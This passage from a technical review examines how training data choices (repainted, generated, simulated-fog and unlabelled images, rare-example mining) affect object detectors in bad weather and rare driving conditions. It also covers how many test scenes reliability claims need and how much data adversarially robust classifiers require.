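| BDD100K, real snow | 27.8 → 27.7 | 23.6 → 24.2 | 14% |
| BDD100K, real night | 30.0 → 30.0 | 21.5 → 22.5 | 12% |

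The last column divides the gain under the shift by the original gap between the ordinary and shifted scores. The repainted copies noticeably lowered the ordinary score only on COCO. The gains in real snow and at night are a point or less, far below the 7.5 points in computed fog, but the detector had also lost less in those real conditions. As a share of the loss, these gains are close to the gain on COCO-C. None of the training images contained added fog or snow, so these results show that a broad change to the training set helped somewhat with conditions it does not imitate.

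Repainted images have their full effect only when the detector itself is trained on them. When Michaelis and colleagues used them, alongside ordinary images, only to pretrain the backbone, the score rose by 4.9 points on Pascal-C and 0.5 points on COCO-C.

Noise is even easier to add. In one of their runs, Gupta and colleagues altered ordinary images at random with Gaussian noise, blur, missing pixels, compression and changes of colour and brightness. The resulting detector scored 0.9 points higher in fog, 0.3 in rain and 1.7 in snow than one trained only with geometric changes such as flipping and scaling. A milder mix of colour changes and light blur did better than the noise run in fog and rain and about as well in snow. However, each effect in the noise run had only a 1 percent chance of being applied to an image, so the training included few noisy images and the experiment is a poor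 test of heavier noise training.

Adding more altered images can stop improving robustness. Pettersen and Zhu examined a traffic-cone detector that a student racing team had built and then trained further in several rounds. After a round with synthetic images of seven weather and lighting conditions, the average strength an effect had to reach before the detector's output changed rose from 83.9 to 89.6 percent. Two more rounds, one with real bad-weather images, brought no further improvement.

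The average also includes a loss for snow, where that strength fell from 72.4 to at most 69.7 percent even though the synthetic images included snow. For sun flare, it rose from 65 to 92.5 percent. The rounds with synthetic images also added pictures of orange cones, which had been rare in the training set, so the weather images may not have caused all of these changes.

### Pictures from an image generator

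Image generators can produce conditions that camera crews would rarely encounter. For *Time to Shine*, Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll asked ChatGPT for 300 descriptions of cars in each of fog, rain and snow, and gave these to Midjourney, which generates images from text. They selected 1,538 of the roughly 18,000 images and drew boxes around the cars by hand. Distant cars were sometimes deformed, and the team labelled these only if a person could still recognise them.

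They then fine-tuned detectors pretrained on COCO and compared training sets of the same size. The scores below are for Faster R-CNN on the class "car", averaged over several test sets per condition. Most of these test sets contain real photographs, but the fog tests include synthetic fog.

| Fine-tuning images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 clear | 0.430 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.537 |
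| 512 clear, 512 generated fog | 0.423 | 0.532 | 0.436 | 0.555 |
| 512 clear, 512 generated snow | 0.422 | 0.503 | 0.432 | 0.561 |
| 2,048 clear | 0.429 | 0.489 | 0.435 | 0.539 |
| 512 clear, 1,538 generated (all types) | 0.419 | 0.524 | 0.437 | 0.561 |

Doubling the number of clear images did not improve the score in fog. Replacing half of 1,024 clear images with generated fog images raised that score by 4.0 points but lowered the clear-weather score by 0.7 points. The fog images also raised the snow score by 1.8 points. Rain scores hardly changed under any training recipe, perhaps because many of the rainy test images look much like clear ones.

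A computed fog effect achieved about half of this gain without new images. Rothmeier and colleagues applied it to half of the 1,024 clear images with a probability of 25 percent, so it altered roughly 130 images at a time. The fog score rose from 0.492 to 0.513 and the clear score stayed at 0.430. Similar overlays of snowflakes, rain streaks and raindrops made little difference to Faster R-CNN.

Results for two of the other detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, weaken the case for generated images. Before any fine-tuning, the COCO-trained detectors scored 0.448 and 0.450 in fog. Fine-tuning on 1,024 clear images lowered these scores to 0.410 and 0.383, and the best mixture with generated images brought them back only to 0.446 and 0.433. COCO is far larger and more varied than a few thousand street scenes, and fine-tuning seems to have erased part of what the detectors had learned from it. For these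 detectors, the generated images mostly made up for losses caused by fine-tuning. That recovery would look like a gain in robustness if the only baseline were fine-tuning on clear images.

### Unlabelled images from the target setting

A car company can record any amount of foggy video, but labelling it is expensive. Ramamonjison, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2021), in *SimROD*, let a larger detector do the labelling. Their method has four steps:

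1. Train a large detector, the teacher, on labelled ordinary images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and keep the boxes it predicts with at least 40 percent confidence.
3. Adapt the teacher to these images. At first, change only its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Then predict the boxes again and train all layers.
4. Train the smaller detector that will be deployed, using the adapted teacher's boxes for the unlabelled images.

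In the last two steps, every training picture is a collage of four crops that mixes ordinary and target images. Each collage therefore contains some hand-drawn boxes, which limits the harm from the teacher's mistakes.

The main experiment used 5,011 labelled photographs from PASCAL VOC and up to 11,540 unlabelled ones, to which the researchers applied the corruptions of Pascal-C at medium severity. With YOLOv5s, a small detector, AP50 under corruption rose as follows:

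| Unlabelled corrupted images | Score under corruption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | |
| About 115 (1%) | 59.0 | +16.6 |
| About 1,150 (10%) | 64.1 | +21.8 |
| 11,540 (100%) | 68.0 | +25.6 |
| 11,540 with hand-drawn boxes | 71.2 | +28.8 |

The first 115 images appear to raise the score more than the next 11,000, but adding them also introduces the rest of the method. With all the images but no larger teacher, the score was 60.4 instead of 68.0. The later rows show the effect of extra images more clearly because only the number of images changes. Across those rows, the first tenfold increase added about five points and the second about four. The labelled images still matter, because with 1 percent of both kinds, 165 images in all, the gain was only 4.5 points.

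The method did not lower scores on unaltered images. YOLOv5s's score on PASCAL VOC rose from 75.9 to 80.1. On COCO, the score of a medium-sized version stayed at about 36.8, while its score on corrupted images rose from 22.0 to 28.5.

These results are not comparable with other Pascal-C scores, because the training images contained the test corruptions, which the benchmark's rules forbid. The experiment is still relevant to a team that knows where its cameras will be used, because that team can collect images of the actual conditions. How closely the images match those conditions matters, since Ramamonjison and colleagues saw large gains when the training severity was close to the test severity.

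They also tried real changes of setting. They adapted a detector trained on KITTI to unlabelled images from Cityscapes, which was recorded with a different car and camera. Its AP50 for cars rose from 31.6 to 45.7, while training on labelled Cityscapes images gave 56.2. The unlabelled images closed 57 percent of the gap, compared with 89 percent on Pascal-C.

When a detector trained on photographs was adapted to watercolours, 1,000 unlabelled paintings raised its score from 37.5 to 55.6, and another 52,800 added only 3.2 points. The 2026 fog experiment fits this pattern, since about 800 labelled images from the target location and camera helped far more than the whole simulated set. A small sample from the target setting seems to provide most of the benefit, provided the detector can already recognise the objects.

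### Why the benefit stays close to the training condition

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), as cited by Michaelis and colleagues, found that fine-tuning classifiers on one type of corruption did not improve their performance on other types. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found, as Ramamonjison and colleagues summarise it, that the similarity between an alteration used in training and the corruption in the test strongly predicts the error under that corruption. Broad mixtures of alterations do better than specialised ones on corruptions that differ from the training images.

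A plausible explanation is that each corruption damages the image differently. Noise changes pixels independently of their neighbours, so a network trained on noisy images can learn to ignore fine grain and rely on larger outlines. This should help with any fine-grained noise, but much less with fog, which adds no grain and weakens the large outlines themselves. It should also help little with blur, which removes fine detail without adding grain.

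The gains can be uneven, as the detector results of Ramamonjison and colleagues show. They compared repainted photographs with DeepAugment, which passes photographs through an image-processing network with randomly disturbed weights. Both recipes added about 11,500 altered images to the 5,011 ordinary ones, so part of the gain over ordinary training may come from having more images, but the two recipes can still be compared with each other. The scores are AP50 for YOLOv5s on Pascal-C.

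| Test corruption | Ordinary training | Repainted images | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.7 | 41.5 | 50.5 |
| Pixelation | 46.5 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| Fog | 59.7 | 67.6 | 70.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 47.0 | 59.1 | 51.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 42.4 | 52.1 | 55.4 |

DeepAugment is 3.3 points ahead of the repainted images on average, but 7.5 points behind on elastic distortion, which bends the outlines of objects. The average depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. If Pascal-C contained five kinds of bending and one kind of noise, the repainted images would probably have the higher average, with no change in either detector.

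A higher benchmark score can therefore mean that a detector has become more robust in general, or only that its training images resemble the test images. Simulated fog is the clearest example of the second in the detector literature, because training on it raised scores in fog from the same simulator but not in real fog. Testing a detector on a condition unlike any in its training can distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues define such a test for XWOD, in which a detector trains on six kinds of weather and is scored on the seventh, but they report no results for it.

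### Dividing a labelling budget

When the number of training images is fixed, each bad-weather image replaces an ordinary one. Rothmeier and colleagues measured this trade-off by training Faster R-CNN on about 1,536 images and raising the share of generated bad-weather images in steps of 20 percentage points. In clear weather, the model's score fell gradually as that share grew. In fog and snow, it rose until 80 percent of the images were generated. When all the images were generated, scores dropped sharply in every condition, including fog and snow.

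The fog experiment supplies enough numbers for a worked example with foggy images. Suppose a team can label 100,000 images and has to choose the foggy share, f. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Both kinds of image cost the same.
- In fog, one foggy image is worth ten clear ones, as in the mixed-density results for Faster R-CNN.
- In clear weather, a foggy image is worth half a clear one. (The full mixed-fog set scored 0.308 there, and half of the clear set scored 0.309.)
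- Scores grow logarithmically, by 6.6 points per tenfold increase in clear weather and by 5.8 in fog.
- The values of the two kinds of image simply add up in a mixed set, which the fog experiment did not test.

For the clear test, the mixed set is then worth (1 − f) + 0.5f = 1 − 0.5f times as much as an all-clear set. For the fog test, it is worth 0.1(1 − f) + f, compared with 0.1 for an all-clear set, which is 1 + 9f times as much. The changes in points are

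clear: 6.6 log₁₀(1 − 0.5f)

fog: 5.8 log₁₀(1 + 9f)

The last two columns of the table average these changes for places where 10 or 30 percent of driving happens in fog.

| Foggy share of the budget | Clear | Fog | Average, 10% fog | Average, 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1 | +1.6 | +0.03 | +0.38 |
| 25% | −0.4 | +3.0 | −0.05 | +0.62 |
| 50% | −0.8 | +4.3 | −0.31 | +0.71 |
| 80% | −1.5 | +5.3 | −0.79 | +0.57 |
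| 100% | −2.0 | +5.8 | −1.21 | +0.35 |

The best share of the budget to spend on fog is about 8 percent at the first location and 47 percent at the second. But the average scores barely change near these shares, and differences of a few tenths of a point are smaller than the variation between training runs. The fog score changes much more, so a safety team might prefer to limit how far the clear-weather score can fall. If it accepts a loss of half a point, it can spend about a third of the budget on fog and raise the fog score by 3.4 points.

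The answer is sensitive to the first assumption. If a foggy image costs twice as much, because crews have to wait for fog, the best share of spending on foggy images in the foggier place falls from 47 to 18 percent. The bottom row of the table is also too favourable. In the experiment, replacing all clear images with mixed fog lowered the score by 2.7 points in clear weather and raised it by 6.3 in fog. These values all come from simulated fog, so a real foggy image could be worth much more or much less than ten clear ones.

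A pilot study can replace the assumptions with measurements. The team could label 2,000 ordinary images and 2,000 bad-weather images, then train the same detector on sets of 2,000 with 0, 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent bad weather. Training three times on each mixture would take 15 runs, all with the same number of training steps. The test images should be real, cover both kinds of weather and come from roads not in the training set. Repeating the pilot with half as many images would show whether the best share of bad weather changes as the set grows. Under the logarithmic formula it stays the same, but if the score on ordinary images has begun to level off, the full budget should probably contain a larger share of bad weather than the pilot suggests.

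## Rare conditions and the number of images needed to cover them

A team can only spend part of its labelling budget on fog if it has recorded enough fog. If its cars record whatever they meet, a condition that makes up a fraction p of driving appears in about Np of N random images. For bad weather p is often small, as the shares compiled by Rothmeier and colleagues show:

| Dataset | Fog | Rain | Snow | Clear |
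|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENSE | 14.7% | 2.1% | 35.9% | 47.2% |
| BDD100K | 0.2% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 82.8% |
| nuScenes | none | 19.4% | none | 80.6% |
| Cityscapes and KITTI | none | none | none | 100% |

About 200 of BDD100K's 100,000 labelled images show fog. Rothmeier and colleagues left these images out of their tests because they judged the fog too weak to differ much from clear weather. The DENSE project, which produced the Seeing Through Fog dataset, deliberately sought out bad weather, but only 2.3 percent of the 1.4 million frames it collected show fog.

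### Counting images, then counting drives

If a condition appears in a fraction p of images, a team has to record about k/p random images to expect k that show it. In the fog experiment, roughly 800 real foggy images made a large difference, so the next table uses 800 as the target k, with BDD100K's fog share as p. The shares for night (30 percent) and for images with a cyclist (5 percent) are assumptions, and the calculation treats fog, night and the presence of a cyclist as independent.

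| Condition | Frequency | Expected in 100,000 images | Random images needed for 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.2% | 200 | 400,000 |
| Fog at night | 0.06% | 60 | 1.3 million |
| Fog at night with a cyclist | 0.003% | 3 | 27 million |

Treating the conditions as independent gives only a first estimate. Fog often forms at night, so the second row overestimates the number of images needed, and fewer people cycle in the dark, so the third underestimates it. Still, each added requirement multiplies that number, and a list of weather, lighting, road and object types soon contains thousands of combinations.

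Frame counts overstate how well a dataset covers rare conditions, because frames from the same drive are often alike. Fog usually lasts for a whole 20-second scene, so when one frame is foggy, the other 199 tend to be too. In a dataset the size of the Waymo Open Dataset (230,000 frames in 1,150 scenes), a fog share of 0.2 percent means 460 foggy frames, but they would come from only two or three scenes. If each scene has a 0.2 percent chance of being foggy, one such dataset in ten would contain no fog.

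A standard correction for this kind of clustering is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per scene, and r is the correlation between frames of the same scene in whatever is being counted. For fog r is close to 1, and the 230,000 frames count as about 1,150. For a cyclist who rides past in a few seconds r is lower. At r = 0.1 the same frames count as about 11,000. Scenes recorded on the same day also share their weather, so for fog the number of different foggy days may be the better count.

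### An argument that rare cases cost more than their share

Counting shows how often a condition appears in the training set, but not how many appearances the network needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the network needs more appearances of a condition the rarer it is. They analyse a small network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example.

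In their construction, 90 percent of the examples are slight variations of one common input, which has two equally correct labels. A coin flip decides which one the network is shown. The other 10 percent are spread over many rare inputs, each with one fixed label. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In T training steps, a rare input with frequency p appears about pT times. Each time, it pushes one particular combination of weights in the same direction. This is the signal, and it grows as pT.
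2. The common examples also move the weights, even after the network has learned that both labels are equally likely, because each example shows only one of them. These pushes average to zero, but like a random walk they leave a typical displacement that grows as √T.
3. In a space with d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each such push falls along the direction that matters for the rare input. The noise is therefore about √(T/d).
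4. The ratio of signal to noise is pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td). The network learns the rare input reliably only when this ratio reaches some constant, so T has to be at least of order 1/(dp²).

Under simple counting, an input half as common takes twice as many examples. Here it takes four times as many.

The last part of the argument turns this into a learning curve. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common rare input has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. With β = 2, the tenth input on the list is 100 times rarer than the first, and with β = 1.25 it is 18 times rarer, so a smaller β means that more of the total lies far down the list. If the network has learned every input before the i-th, its remaining error ε is the combined frequency of all the others, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Eliminating i gives p ∝ ε^(β/(β−1)), and inserting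 this into the condition on T gives

T ∝ 1 / (d ε^(2β/(β−1))), or ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)) for a fixed d

A simpler model shows how much of this slowness comes from the noise. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a learner that memorises every labelled item and makes errors only on items it has never seen. With the same Zipf distribution, its error falls as n^(−(β−1)/β), where n is the number of examples and the exponent is exactly twice as large as the earlier one.

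| β | Exponent, counting only | Exponent with noise | Data to halve the error, counting only | Data to halve the error, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

So a heavy tail makes learning slow even without noise, and noise squares the factor. *Learning Curve Theory* and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) both show that without a tail, when K situations are equally common, the unseen share falls exponentially with the number of examples n, as e^(−n/K). With 1,000 equally common situations, 3,000 examples leave 5 percent unseen.

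### How well the argument fits a detector

The noise in step 2 depends on common examples having partly random labels. Driving decisions fit this description well, since a driver behind a slow lorry may overtake or wait, and the recording shows only one choice. Bounding-box labels are much less random, because a clearly visible car has one correct class and nearly one correct box. Once a detector has learned ordinary cars, further examples of them should therefore change its weights very little. Some randomness remains in labelling mistakes and in the boxes of half-hidden or distant objects, so a detector probably lies between the two columns of the table, closer to the counting one.

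The noise condition also matters only for very rare inputs. For an input to appear at least once, T must be at least about 1/p, and 1/(dp²) exceeds this only if p is below 1/d. With d = 1,000 as an illustration and the unknown constants ignored, the noise condition requires 250 examples for fog (p = 0.002), fewer than the 500 needed for fog to appear once. For fog at night with a cyclist, the noise condition requires 1.1 million examples, compared with 33,000 for one appearance. Nobody has established what d would be for a real detector.

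The limit that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive comes from SGD. The rare inputs in their construction have fixed labels, so Hutter's memorising learner would get each of them right after seeing it once. Their derivation therefore does not support their description of the result as a sign of "fundamental information-theoretic limits".

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied a related question, how the training method affects learning on rare classes. They built a dataset of handwritten digits in which half of the images belonged to ten common classes and the other half to about 10,000 classes with five images each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, made progress on both halves. They found the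 same gap when they trained a larger image classifier on photographs with Zipf-like class frequencies.

These experiments support the claim that ordinary gradient descent neglects rare cases, but they point to a cause other than sampling noise, because the slowdown also appeared when every step used the whole training set. In Kunstner and colleagues' simplified example, the number of steps grows as 1/p instead of 1/p². The experiments measured how well the networks fitted their training images, so the results do not show how many different images a rare class needs. The slowdown could still affect detectors, since many of them, including those of Rothmeier and colleagues, are trained with SGD.

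The construction is also pessimistic because it treats every rare input as unrelated to the rest and gives it an arbitrary label. A cyclist in fog at night shares features with cyclists by day and cars in fog, so a detector that has learned to recognize those may need few examples of the combination. However, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, without a proof or an experiment, that deeper networks would scale even worse.

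They trained no network and did not measure β on driving data. Both run Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and they present its tool for finding rare scenarios as the remedy. Readers can check the mathematics without trusting them, but this commercial interest is a reason to scrutinize their choice of assumptions more closely.

### The exponent attributed to the Chinchilla law

The main empirical support Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite is the Chinchilla law, a formula for the loss of language models. By their account, the error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10^20 times as much data.

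The original paper gives a different number. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is here the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The data exponent is 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponent is 0.37. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtained 0.35 from another dataset. With 0.28, a hundredfold reduction in the removable part of the loss takes about 14 million times as much data, and with 0.37 about 300,000 times. These are huge factors, but they are 13 or more orders of magnitude smaller than 10^20.

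Progress does look that slow when measured by total loss. Most of a large language model's loss is a constant, 1.69, that no amount of data removes. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula predicts that doubling the training text lowers the total loss by only about 1 percent. But the total loss can't fall a hundredfold because it can't go below 1.69, so the calculation has to refer to the removable part.

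The choice of β is also questionable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call β = 2 typical of natural language, but the usual form of Zipf's law for words, which Kunstner and colleagues cite, has β = 1. At that value the predicted exponent would be zero. Word frequencies may also be the wrong thing to count. Researchers have not settled where scaling laws come from, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes their derivation from power laws in the data as "a popular suggestion". The general point that rare cases are learned late still holds, but the specific exponent of 0.1 for driving has little support.

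### Searching for rare examples instead of waiting for them

In both models, the training examples arrive at random. But a company with a large archive can search it for rare cases and label only those. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) measured how much labelling this saves on the Waymo Open Dataset. They labelled a random 10 percent of the training scenes, trained a lidar-based 3D detector on them, and treated the other 90 percent as an unlabelled archive.

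Their method runs the detector over the archive and records its internal description of each object it finds. A second model estimates how common each description is. People then label the least common objects, following each one through its whole scene to form a track, and an automatic labeller handles the rest. Each search method selected 1,268 tracks, about 3 percent of the archive, and the researchers checked the results by counting the vehicles longer than seven metres in each selection.

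| Selection method | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without distant or sparsely scanned objects | 24.6% |
| Rarity of the internal description | 30.6% |
| Rarity, without distant or sparsely scanned objects | 31.9% |

The best method found about 400 large vehicles. Random selection would have needed about 15,500 labelled tracks, 12 times as many, to find the same number. If the 1/(dp²) rule held, making an input 12 times as common in training would cut the number of training steps it needs by a factor of 144, so the argument about noise also supports searching for rare examples.

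With the automatic labeller but no search, the detector's AP on large vehicles was 43.6, compared with 60.2 for a detector trained on human labels for every scene. Adding human labels for the selected 3 percent raised the score by 31 percent, to about 57. With 6 percent, the detector matched the fully human-labelled one on both ordinary and large vehicles, using about 16 percent as many human labels. Some of that saving came from the automatic labeller, which did nearly as well as people on common vehicles.

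Removing distant objects helped because an object can be hard to detect without being rare. A car that returns only a few laser points is hard to detect however many such cars the training set contains, much like a car hidden in dense fog. When Jiang and colleagues used the true labels to select the detector's mistakes, they collected mostly hard objects, which did not improve the detector. Selecting the largest vehicles improved detection only for large vehicles.

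However, vehicles over seven metres are not especially rare. About 4 percent of the vehicles in the dataset fall outside the ordinary size range, making them about 20 times as common as fog in BDD100K. *VLMine* (2024), which uses a vision-language model to search for rare objects in the same setting, calls size-based groups "far from ideal" for measuring performance on the tail. The method can also rank only objects that the detector has found, so labellers never see a cyclist that the detector misses completely.

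Mobileye's tool, Meteor, tries to avoid that last problem by starting from known failures. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe how a vision-language model proposes a reason for a failure, such as a car bonnet hiding pedestrians' legs. Meteor then searches millions of hours of indexed video for similar scenes and checks whether the detector fails there too. If it does, those scenes are added to the training data, with generated video to fill gaps. The paper gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with random collection.

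Searching an archive for a rare condition reduces the number of images a team has to label, but not the number it has to record. To find k images of a condition that appears in a fraction p of frames, the archive must still contain about k/p images, and a search through nuScenes for fog returns nothing. The cost per image does fall, because recording a frame costs far less than drawing its boxes.

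### The number of tests needed to show reliability

A safety team also has to show that the detector works in the rare condition, and this can take more data than the training. Suppose that the true failure rate is q and that n independent tests produce no failure. The chance of this is (1 − q)^n. Setting it to 5 percent gives

q ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure support, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes 4,700 tests.

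The tests have to be independent, so a 20-second scene counts as one test, not 200. The table shows how much random driving it would take to collect 3,000 scenes of each condition, assuming the same frequencies as before.

| Condition | Random scenes needed | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3,000 | 17 |
| Fog | 1.5 million | 8,300 |
| Fog at night | 5 million | 28,000 |
| Fog at night with a cyclist | 100 million | 560,000 |

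For comparison, the Waymo logs that Li and colleagues drew on contained about six billion lidar frames, or roughly 170,000 hours at ten frames per second. That would be enough for fog at night but not for the condition in the last row of the table. A standard of 1 in 1,000 is also modest for a detector that has to detect many cyclists. Making the standard ten times stricter multiplies every number in the table by ten.

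One large random test cannot replace separate tests for each condition. If a detector passes 100,000 independent random scenes without a failure, its overall failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. That is also the assumed frequency of scenes with a cyclist in fog at night, so the detector could fail in every such scene and still be consistent with the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the similar example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. A system that always fails in this situation can still have a long average time between failures, because the situation is very rare.

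Searching an archive reduces the number of test scenes that people have to label. But if the search relies on the detector under test, the test will omit scenes where it detected nothing, and the measured failure rate will be too low. Searching by weather records or data from a second sensor is safer. A team that finds a failure and trains on it also needs new scenes to check whether the fix worked, since the old ones are now part of the training set.

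## Data requirements for worst-case perturbations

The test counts in the previous section assume that a detector encounters scenes at random. An attacker instead searches for the image change that most harms a particular model's performance. Learning to withstand such changes can take far more data than learning to withstand random ones, and researchers have proved how much more for some simple statistical models of the data. Nearly all the results come from classifiers, most of them trained on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels.

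### Random noise and the worst case

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two classes by the sign of the sum. Suppose all the weights have size 1 and each pixel value may change by ε. Random changes mostly cancel, typically moving the sum by ε√d. In the worst case, all the changes move the sum in the same direction, for a total of εd, which is √d times as far. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1,100 for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, a common input size for detectors.

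Adversarial training is the usual defence. At every training step, a program searches for a harmful change to each image within the size limit, and the network learns to give the right answer for the altered image. The search makes each step take about nine times as much computation, and a stronger search may still find changes that cause errors in the trained network.

Certified accuracy avoids this uncertainty. It is the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the limit can alter the label. A 1-Lipschitz network allows such a proof because its output never changes by more than its input does. If the correct class scores more than √2 × ε above every other class, no change of total length ε can alter the label. Another method, randomized smoothing, takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the image, which is slow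 and gives a guarantee only with high probability.

The size limits vary between studies. Attack tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Certified results often limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to 36/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length about 12 times that limit, so scores under the two limits are not comparable.

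### A model in which robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that the gap between ordinary and robust learning can be large even in a very simple setting. Their images are points in d dimensions, in two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1:

x = yθ + σz

Here θ is the centre of one class and −θ that of the other, z is random noise with spread 1 in every dimension, and σ sets its strength. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and σ grows as d^(1/4). A learner averages n examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result as its weights. The argument runs as follows:

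1. Each weight equals the true entry of θ plus an error of about σ/√n.
2. On a new image, the true parts of the weights agree in every dimension and add about d to the score of the correct class. The errors mostly cancel, so a single example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy.
3. A worst-case perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The errors do not cancel in this sum. When they are large, the loss is about 0.8 × εdσ/√n.
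4. The score stays positive only if this loss is smaller than d, so n has to exceed about 0.64 × ε²σ², which grows as ε²√d.

The next table shows this calculation for ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 × d^(1/4), assuming every entry of θ is 1 or −1.

| Dimensions | Examples for 99% ordinary accuracy | Examples for 99% accuracy in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 | 15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 117 |

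Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method can avoid this growth. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every method misclassifies roughly half of the perturbed images. With so few examples, even the best estimate of θ has entries smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an image, leaving the learner no information about the class.

The proof assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance and that the noise is strong. Real photographs may be less noisy, and an image network's design already builds in some knowledge of what pictures look like. The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every pixel is black or white, rounding each value removes the perturbation and one example is again enough. Adding this rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white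 handwritten digits, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

Experiments show the same gap on real images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47 percent of new ones, while its ordinary accuracy was 87 percent. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on images it had seen, which suggests that it had too little training data. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which a larger training set lowers an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered images.

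### Filling the gap without labels

Most of the extra images do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that a robust classifier has to be correct on the original image and keep its answer when the image changes slightly. Only the first requirement depends on the label.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the two-Gaussian model, the number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is also enough for robust accuracy if the learner has enough unlabelled examples. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to guess the remaining labels, and averages all the examples after multiplying each by its label. The guesses are right more often than wrong, so the average still points towards θ. The total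 number of examples rises by only a constant factor, although that factor is 72 in their proofs.

They used the same procedure on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training as the last step. An ordinary classifier picked 500,000 suitable pictures from a large web collection and labelled them. Accuracy under attack rose from 55.4 percent, for the best earlier model without extra images, to 62.5 percent, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.7 percent. About half of the gain in robustness came from the first 100,000 pictures. Using the same 500,000 pictures without adversarial training gave 0 percent accuracy under attack.

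On SVHN, 531,000 extra images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3 to 86.0 percent without their labels and to 86.4 percent with them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise reports that unlabelled images bring over 95 percent of the gain from labelled ones. In Carmon and colleagues' tests, extra images still helped when only half of them were relevant, but they helped less. Using unlabelled images to train a detector could save a lot on annotation, because boxes cost more than class names, but guessed boxes are also more likely to be wrong than guessed class names.

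### Whether a fixed network can use the data

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network has to be. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Suppose that the labels are partly random and that a network with p weights fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than this randomness should allow, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

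L ≥ √(nd/p)

To memorise n training examples of dimension d smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant L near 1, a network needs about nd weights, although about n would be enough to memorise them without smoothness. The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions which means that a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all points. A given smooth function therefore has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of fitting n random labels. A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so probably none of the smooth ones fits unless p reaches nd/L².

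With p fixed, quadrupling the number of images doubles the lower bound on L. The bound applies only while the network memorises noise, which a small network may be unable to do with many images, so it does not show that extra images make a fixed detector more fragile. Bubeck and Sellke also note that stopping training early can prevent this memorisation. The theorem concerns the fit to the training images, so it does not predict accuracy on new ones.

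They estimate that robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative, and the result depends on d. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so d should be an effective dimension, well below the pixel count. They assume d is a few thousand but also cite an estimate of about 40, which would give only 560 million weights.

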